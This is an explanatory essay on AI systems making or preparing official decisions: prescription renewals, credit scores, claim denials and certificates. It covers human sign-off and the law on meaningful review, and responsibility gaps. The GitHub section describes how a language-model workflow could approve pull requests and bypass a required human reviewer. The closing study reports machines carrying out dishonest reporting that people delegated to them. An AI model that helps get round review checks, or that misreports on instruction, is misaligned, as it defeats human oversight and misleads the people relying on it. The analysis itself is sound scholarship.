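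Doctronic's executives treat their system as part of medical practice, which the states regulate. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and that an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot. IDx-DR had federal authorisation to read images, while Doctronic had a state's permission to renew prescriptions, and neither permission substitutes for the other.

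### What a pharmacist may act on

A more accurate system may have no permission to make diagnoses at all. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested an AI system on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed about 80% of them correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the gap overstates the system's advantage in a real clinic, though newer models are stronger.

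Suppose a patient in Salt Lake City shows her pharmacist such a system's correct answer that she should continue taking apixaban, and the pharmacist finds it convincing. If her prescription has run out, the pharmacist still cannot treat the answer as a new prescription. Suppose instead that Doctronic's system, which may be worse at diagnosis, sends a renewal for the same drug. The pharmacist may act on it if the pilot has reached the phase for that group of drugs and the renewal meets the agreement's conditions, subject to the unsettled federal questions.

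Pharmacists see many prescriptions a day and cannot repeat the diagnosis behind each one, so they need a source they can identify and a physician they can call. The rule serves these needs, even though it favors the less accurate source. Doctronic's renewals are labeled as AI-produced, and a pharmacist who has doubts can refer any of them to one of the company's physicians. A patient's printout from a better model comes with neither safeguard, and the pharmacist cannot tell whether the patient left something out when she described her condition.

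The agreement would not cover a butalbital renewal by Doctronic's system today, even if the drug suited the patient. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises further questions for pharmacies that work across state lines, because Utah's waiver does not change another state's law.

The unlicensed model's output can still affect what the pharmacist does. If it includes a warning that apixaban will interact dangerously with another of the patient's medicines, the pharmacist has good reason to check before supplying either, because a warning doesn't need a licence to count as evidence. The patient can also take the printout to a doctor, who may agree and write the prescription herself.

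### Laws for and against

In 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for some supporting tasks. Nevada banned offering AI as a provider of mental health care the same year. California made it unlawful for developers to imply that an AI system holds a health-care licence.

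A more permissive law that Texas passed in 2025 lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, review the records that the system creates and tell patients about their use of AI. The practitioner still makes the diagnosis. Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, are also waiving some rules for AI companies.

Utah has also made agreements with companies other than Doctronic and Nolla. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's system may renew psychiatric drugs but must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. An earlier agreement allowed Dentacor to help diagnose certain dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. By October 2026 the state had also authorised August AI to renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness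 to design pelvic-floor exercise plans, though neither pilot had begun.

Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed moving beyond temporary waivers to formal licences for AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. A system with its own licence would be closer to an office-holder than Doctronic's system, which needs a physician of record. In Congress, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in January 2025 that would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. According to Perrone, state and federal laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals in July 2026.

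### The doctors' objections and the case for access

Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the board but was speaking for himself, told Perrone that its members had learned of the programme from the news. He often finds that a patient's history has changed after six months, so a drug that was suitable before may no longer be. A blood thinner, for example, becomes dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The AMA has also warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes".

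The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The physician review addressed the immediate worry about unreviewed prescriptions, but not the board's concern about later phases, in which the system would send renewals before any physician review. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

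Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks the state should have demanded evidence about renewals before the launch. Doctronic had offered a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, conducted by its own scientists. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned in 99.2%. These figures provide little evidence about the risk that worries Smith, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

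The company argues that its chatbot would improve access to care because Utah has too few doctors. All but five of the state's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least some areas, and patients who cannot renew a prescription may stop taking a drug they need. Doctors' offices also often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so a chatbot that asks about side effects every time might be more careful than the present routine, even if it is less careful than a full appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up this comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record and weighed the benefit against the information prescribers ordinarily have.

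Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income and jobs. Doctors do have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, as Doctronic has in expanding AI prescribing, but neither interest is evidence of whether the blood thinners are safe to renew by chat.

The evidence on access is better for eye screening. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. The AI result was abnormal for 25 patients, all of whom therefore needed a specialist's examination, but nine of them did not get one.

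## If a person signs what the machine produced, whose decision is it?

Doctronic's renewals may eventually carry the name of a physician who has not looked at the case. Most institutions that let software prepare official acts still require a person to sign off, formally adopting what the system produced. A signature can make the act valid, show that someone judged the case, and identify who is responsible for it, but it doesn't necessarily do all three.

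### What a signature adds

Suppose that under a city's rules, a refusal of housing takes effect when an authorised officer signs it. An officer opens none of the files and signs forty refusals that a program drafted. The city has refused all forty applicants, because the rules require only an authorised officer's signature. A trainee who reads every file and reaches better conclusions has not refused anyone, because the trainee isn't authorised to sign.

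A legislature can also require the officer to have considered the case, and the majority in *Pintarich* in effect read such a condition into Australian tax law. Where no such condition applies, a refusal that the officer signed without reading may still be unlawful, since public law often obliges officials to consider each case, but the applicant has to get a court or tribunal to set it aside.

The signature is weak evidence that someone judged the case, because it looks the same whether the officer spent an hour on the file or a second. It is more useful for identifying who answers for the refusal. The applicant can write to the officer and demand reasons even if the officer never saw the file. But an officer who did not consider the case can only explain how the system works, or work out reasons afterwards.

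*Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, raises the possibility that thinking is a duty officials cannot delegate. If so, a valid signature does not discharge that duty. Courts and regulators have had to decide how much thought is enough, mostly under data protection law.

### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee issue the final letter.

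The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A lender had turned down an applicant, whom the court called OQ, after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

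The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, the judges noted that a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". They also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because OQ could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

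The refusal was still the lender's under contract law, whoever signed it, even though the judgment meant that a decision for the purposes of Article 22 had already taken place at SCHUFA. The question "whose decision is it?" can therefore have two correct answers, depending on the rule being applied.

The test depends on how lenders behave, and the CJEU did not presume that they all follow the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that German courts reached differing results in the two years after the judgment. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. That case concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and arose after a telephone company refused someone a contract worth €10 a month. In September 2025, according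 to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian regulator barred another credit agency, KSV1870, from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without the complainant's consent.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice returned to SCHUFA in October 2026, after four people complained that the agency had told them too little about their scores. The court set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) summarises the ruling's test as whether the score was decisive in a company's decision about the contract. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) adds that the court specified what people must set out when they demand details of the calculation.

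This is awkward for applicants, because the lender knows how its staff use the score and the applicant usually does not. In the critical commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model.

### Uber's human reviewers

In the SCHUFA case, another company acted on the result of the automated step. In the Netherlands, drivers sued Uber over decisions that included dismissals, and Uber argued that its own employees had checked its software's recommendations. A lower court accepted this defence, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. Fountain Court, another barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely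 automated, although people had taken part.

The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 over a related practice. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or poor ratings, and had removed some permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). After the Amsterdam judgment, a reviewer who only clicked "confirm" would not have satisfied the law.

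### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

UK law has contained an express version of this test since 5 February 2026. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in making it. If such a decision is significant and uses personal data, the organisation must tell the person affected about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

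The Act relaxed the previous law, which prohibited most such decisions unless an exception applied. The main remaining restriction is on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that uses ordinary personal data can now either involve a person properly or automate the decision with the safeguards. Section 80 does not make a decision void for lack of human involvement, so a permit refusal that an official signed without properly considering it can still be valid. But the applicant gains rights that a properly considered refusal would not have given them.

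The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explains what it considers "meaningful" review in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should look at the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must take place in every case, not just in spot checks, and before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system does not count as review, because it happens long before anyone considers a particular person.

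The ICO makes an exception for simple rules. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the shop has made the decision and the till only applies it. But a system that examines a tenant's payment history and blocks a lease has made its own decision. This is roughly the point where it becomes harder to account for a machine's acts by treating it as a tool.

Two more provisions of the Act show how flexible the idea of human involvement is. The Secretary of State may declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement, so a minister could deem a person's role meaningful even if the person contributes little. For the intelligence services, Parliament chose a much weaker test. A decision is not "entirely automated" if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if they never used that opportunity.

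In *Humans in the lead* (2026), London's local government technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths advise public bodies that reviews should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". The ICO's guidance was still a draft in the spring, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Asking whether the system works

The new safeguards do not apply if an official takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if an AI recommendation strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule can fill part of this gap. English courts require a public authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know before deciding. Huq thinks this duty extends to learning about the AI system itself, including whether it suits the task and how reliable it is.

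The duty comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools instead of replacing them with comprehensives as previously planned. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary said keeping the grammar schools was unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run an adequate selection without their cooperation.

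For example, a council might use a model to score how vulnerable homeless applicants are. An officer who relies heavily on a low score should ask about the applicant's circumstances. In Huq's view, the council should also know whether anybody has tested the model on people like the applicant, because a model can learn patterns from its training data that don't hold in a new setting. How much the council must find out depends on the statute and on how far the officer relies on the score.

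Huq sets out the limits of this duty. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case, over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the decision about what to investigate belongs mainly to the authority. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so a claimant cannot win just by showing that more inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, since facts about a model become central to a rational decision once officials depend on it.

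Huq's reply is plausible for a council that never asked whether its model worked. It is less useful to someone whose council has a limited but credible test report, because a judge applying the ordinary standard would probably defer to the council. The argument also concerns what the authority knew, so an authority with a well-tested system could satisfy it even if the officer who signs barely reads the file. A claimant also has to find out that AI played a part, without the right to information that applies to solely automated decisions.

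The Home Office has tested one AI tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches policy documents, leaving the decision to officials. Its own 2025 evaluation found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that there was no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate. An official who relies on a faulty summary may consider the claim carefully and still base the decision on an inaccurate account of what the applicant said.

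### Cigna's doctors and their 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, reported on a review system at the health insurer Cigna. The software, called PxDx, checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for under the patient's diagnosis. If the claim did not match the list, the software passed it to one of the company's doctors to be rejected as not medically necessary. The doctors could sign the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

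Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected some 60,000 claims in a single month. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software only sped up payment for common, low-cost services, did not use AI, and ran after patients had received their treatment, so it did not deny anyone care.

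That answers the charge that a machine withheld treatment, but patients could still face the bill. It also doesn't explain the signatures. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, because the rejection contradicts another doctor's judgement about a patient. Nobody can form such a judgement in 1.2 seconds. The signatures turned a mismatch on a list into a medical finding, although the list alone had determined the result.

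California then passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, which bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, and putting their name on the decision is not enough. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. But the law sets no minimum time per case, and regulators would need an insurer's internal records to discover reviews as quick as Cigna's. It also does not cover employers' self-funded health plans, which fall under federal law.

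The ICO found a less extreme version of the same behaviour among British employers, most of whom told it that their recruitment software only supported managers' decisions. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the software grades candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO would treat these rejections as solely automated. Although the manager clicked the button each time, a person may have chosen the successful candidate while software in effect rejected the others in the same round of hiring.

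### Whether careful reviewers catch errors

Cigna's doctors barely looked at what they signed. A harder problem is that reviewers who do look may still accept a machine's mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken twenty hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, while the doctors who received only correct suggestions scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

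The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than deferring to bad advice. An earlier study, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, gives a better idea of deference. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly, and the most experienced did only slightly better. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

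Officials do not always defer to machines more than to people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received advice about whether to keep a school employee or teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In one experiment, they followed negative advice more readily when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority, though a later experiment with civil servants did not reproduce this result. A human reviewer may therefore add prejudice to a decision instead of catching the machine's mistakes.

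A careful reviewer of an accurate system will agree with it nearly every time. A high rate of agreement therefore does not prove rubber-stamping, and none of these studies suggests that it does. A better sign, which the ICO suggested in 2019, is that reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. An institution could go further by putting known errors in the queue, as Qazi and colleagues did, and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

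### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green drew on similar evidence to argue that the 41 oversight policies he examined all rest on an untested assumption, that people can oversee an algorithm well enough to prevent its harms. Some of these policies restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others call for meaningful human input.

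Green thought policies requiring human oversight could do harm as well as fail. A government can present a flawed system as safe because an official makes the final decision, and the agency and its supplier can then blame that official when something goes wrong. Before adopting a system, Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

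Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), share much of Green's scepticism but think catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone might also be there to explain a decision, treat the affected person with respect, or slow the process down. A benefits officer who corrects few of a model's errors may still help a claimant who needs to talk to somebody. On this view, lawmakers should specify the person's role and give them the time, information and authority to perform it. This argument weakens Green's objection to policies meant to provide human contact or explanation, but it offers little to an agency that relies on its reviewers to make a bad model safe.

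In a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. Other people would check the overseers, and some decisions would need more than one person. This largely resembles Green's institutional approach, though Laux is more hopeful about human overseers if others watch them.

The law professor Adam Samaha defends some rubber-stamping. As AUSPUBLAW describes his argument, overworked officials can reach decent decisions with a tolerable use of resources by approving recommendations with little scrutiny. A supervisor who approves an experienced colleague's routine files unread is not obviously doing wrong. The argument depends on good reason to trust whoever prepared the recommendation, and for a machine that means testing it, much as Huq and Green propose. It also supports rubber-stamping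 only where nobody pretends there was more scrutiny than there was, whereas Cigna's patients received letters that presented a doctor's medical judgement.

Keeping a human reviewer can make decisions less accurate. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the machine, but to make the results worse when the machine was better. As systems improve, a reviewer with the power to override them will more often lower accuracy, so an institution that keeps one will need a reason other than catching mistakes.

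### Approving code

Software teams have built independent approval into their tools. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and developing code, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request". The project's administrators can require one or more approvals before anyone adds the change to the main version, and the programmer who proposed the change cannot approve it.

GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can review pull requests. According to GitHub's 2025 documentation, it always leaves a comment, never an approval or a request for changes, so its reviews do not count towards the required number of approvals and cannot block a change. Copilot can also write code and open a pull request itself. The programmer who asked for that work cannot supply the required approval, so another person has to.

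These rules keep one person from changing the software alone, so they apply even if Copilot finds as many bugs as a colleague would. An employee trying to slip in harmful code, or an attacker who had taken over an employee's account, could otherwise ask an AI system to write the change and then approve it. The record would show two contributors, only one of them a person. Copilot's comments can still improve the code, since the programmer may act on any of them.

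A rule that requires a second reviewer cannot make that person read the code. A colleague can approve two thousand lines in a few seconds, and the approval counts as much as a careful one. Administrators can also let software give the approval. GitHub lets projects run automated workflows, and in 2022 it added a setting that stops these workflows from approving pull requests, to keep programmers from using them to avoid a second reviewer. If an administrator allows such approvals, a workflow could send each change to a language model and approve any change the model labels acceptable. The change could then meet the project's review requirement even though no person except its author had read it.

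## Who is responsible when a delegated certification is wrong?

A workflow that approves code on a language model's advice will eventually approve something harmful. When people then ask who is responsible, they may mean who caused the error, who has to answer for it, who pays for the damage, or who can correct it.

Suppose a lift inspectorate lets an AI system issue certificates from sensor data. The system certifies a lift with a worn cable, the lift drops, and a passenger breaks her leg. The engineers who trained the system on data from too few worn cables helped cause the error. The head of the inspectorate must answer for it by explaining to the passenger why a machine was issuing certificates and why it passed this lift. The inspectorate's insurer pays her. Only the registrar may withdraw the certificate, and the lift remains certified until he does.

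With a human inspector, most of these tasks fall to one person. She missed the cable, she can say what she looked at, and she can usually revise her own certificate, although her employer normally pays. Delegating to a machine divides the tasks among several parties, and an institution can handle one and neglect the rest. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's wrong answer, but it did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was.

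### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a learning machine goes wrong, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. He started from the principle that responsibility requires control. People have control over an action if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.

Ordinary machines fit this principle because they come with instructions, written or understood. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and whoever operates it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion.

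A machine that learns while it works has no such fixed specification. Matthias described a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts have changed their own settings since installation. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works, and this one is not a defect in the usual sense.

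In another of Matthias's examples, which is closer to certification, a program looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies, in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, so it will tell some healthy patients that they have cancer. Matthias rejected the idea of having an expert check every result and take responsibility for it, because a clinic with an expert to spare would not need the machine. He also thought society would not give up such machines, and concluded that morality and law would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

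He argued from a lack of control over a particular output to a lack of responsibility for it. He granted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but he treated that as a separate question. For certificates, responsibility for how the system is put into use is the main question, because a certificate, unlike a lift's movement, has an official effect only because an institution gives it one. The inspectorate cannot predict which certificates will be wrong, but it decides whether the system's outputs count as certificates at all, which cases go to a person, and how quickly someone can withdraw a bad certificate. That gives it enough control to be responsible for those choices.

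An authority that knows its system gets one case in a hundred wrong can foresee that some people will receive wrong certificates, and it can prepare for them. Statistics can therefore help, although Matthias thought they were no help, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out a particular failure.

The remaining gap concerns blame. If the inspectorate tested the system well, monitored it and acted on complaints, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the worn cable. Matthias gives the example of a remote-controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, where nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. The passenger with the broken leg still needs money and the registrar still needs to withdraw the certificate, but neither requires finding someone to blame.

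### Promises from a machine that is still learning

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots open a different kind of responsibility gap. After a road accident, the whole community may demand that somebody answer for it, but speech creates obligations towards particular people. If a neighbour promises to mow your lawn and forgets, you are the one who may complain, and he owes the apology to you.

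Löhr imagines "Alexa 2.0", a household assistant that takes a year or so to adapt to its owner. The owner asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the assistant is still learning. In Löhr's view, Amazon has not broken a promise about dinner, because it promised a product that would learn and supplied one. The assistant accepted the instruction, but it seems unable to have obligations to anyone.

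Löhr argues that assertions and promises are hard to understand unless they commit someone. If what the assistant says commits no person or company, and the assistant itself cannot be committed, then either it does not speak at all or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include it. Löhr prefers to widen the notion, because if we deny that chatbots speak, we have no other vocabulary for describing what they do.

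The claim that the company is not committed is the weak step in the argument. Amazon could commit to answering for every instruction its assistant accepts, much as a restaurant answers for a trainee waiter, and customers might reasonably expect it to. Extending responsibility to the assistant also has a drawback. The person with the cold dinner could complain to it, but it has no money and, unless it can reliably explain its own workings, could not give a useful account of what went wrong.

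Löhr accepts that a company is responsible when it uses a chatbot to do business. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the owner an apology and the chocolate. An official certificate is much more like the chocolate than the cold dinner, because the applicant deals with the inspectorate through its system and her claim is against the inspectorate. The first horn of the dilemma is also less damaging here, because a rule can give effect to a certificate even if the assistant's conversational output never amounts to speech.

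### The people who put the machine to work

Many philosophers think AI creates no responsibility gap, because the people behind the machine remain responsible. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, collect several statements of this view. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "nothing but tools" and places responsibility on those who designed, programmed, commissioned, implemented and were supposed to supervise them. Joanna Bryson would normally hold the operator responsible for damage, or the manufacturer if the product was badly made.

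This is a sound starting point, but Véliz's list is long, and each group on it can blame another. The supplier may say that the inspectorate used the system on the wrong lifts, and the inspectorate may say that the supplier overstated the system's accuracy. Somebody has to make a rule about who is held responsible first.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) set rules for attributing an automated system's actions in contracts in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as legislation. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A company whose purchasing program orders 500 printers therefore cannot escape the contract just by showing that none of its staff saw the order. Under an optional article,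 if the company could not reasonably have expected an action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party may not rely on that action.

The default rule determines whose action the order was without an inquiry into anyone's state of mind, so the seller usually knows whom to ask for payment. It does not establish that the user was careless, and the user may still have a claim against the software's supplier. The Model Law covers contracts but not public certificates, so a legislature that wanted the same clarity for certificates would have to provide it separately, as the British Parliament did for the Secretary of State's benefit decisions.

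Sparrow and Flenady claim that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, has not really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady add the common view that machines cannot be responsible for anything, and conclude that machines cannot make claims either.

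They compare AI systems to a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light meter, but she is responsible for that inference. People seldom notice that they have the same responsibility when they rely on machines, because a manufacturer, an employer or a regulator has usually vouched for the equipment.

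The claim seems too strong for ordinary evidence. If an unfamiliar warning light flashes in a lift, a sensible passenger gets out without wondering who vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the passenger takes responsibility for trusting the light. But if relying on an output counts as taking responsibility for it, the condition is very easy to meet.

It is more convincing for certificates, because their purpose is to spare people from judging the evidence. Passengers who rely on a lift's certificate need someone who must answer to them if it is wrong, but they also need grounds for trusting it. As Jülich points out, accepting responsibility does not supply those grounds. A minister who vouches for an untested certification system becomes answerable for it but gives no one a reason to trust the lifts.

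Sparrow and Flenady largely agree, since they normally expect the person who vouches for a result to have some way of telling whether the machine works. She doesn't need to understand its inner workings if she has seen it perform reliably and her peers respect her judgement. But if someone challenges a result, answering that "the machine said so" is only an excuse. Their condition is about what people are justified in believing, so it does not settle whether a certificate is valid.

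### Blame for the nearest person

An institution that has to name a responsible person can choose badly. Sparrow and Flenady warn that people may have to answer for claims they had no means of checking. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how this happens in accidents involving complex automated systems and in the news coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for what a technology did, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

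One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious mistakes in handling the aircraft. But years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and the automation handed over control just when its instruments had failed. Attributing the crash only to pilot error leaves out how the automation's design contributed.

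The same pattern appeared after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. As Löhr notes, the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver bore some blame, since the police concluded that she had been watching a video on her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on one person to stay alert through uneventful hours.

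Certification systems can create the same kind of job. Suppose an officer's name goes on 300 lift certificates a day. She sees the system's conclusion but not the sensor data, and her manager counts every delay against her. If a lift drops, she is easy to blame because hers is the only human name on the certificate, but she cannot explain the result and could not realistically have changed it.

Elish's worry is the opposite of Matthias's, but the same institution can give grounds for both. If nobody clearly controlled the outcome, the public will still want someone to hold responsible, and the signature identifies the officer. A fairer test is whether the officer had the time, information and power to reach a different conclusion. This test would not excuse a doctor who could have opened the patient's file and chose not to.

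### Paying people to misreport

The officer at the end of the process may have too little control. The person who sets up the process has more, but may find it convenient to give vague instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025).

In the first two studies, each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned as many cents for each roll as the number reported, so reporting a higher number than the die showed paid more. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program by writing a rule for what to report for each roll, choosing a set of example reports for the program to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801 and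 let people in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate, which about half of them did. The two studies had very similar results.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

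The less precisely people had to spell out the cheating, the more of them cheated. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how wrong the cheating feels. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has to face what she is doing, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

The 15% needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the "accuracy" end, counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories, so the design of the dial is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

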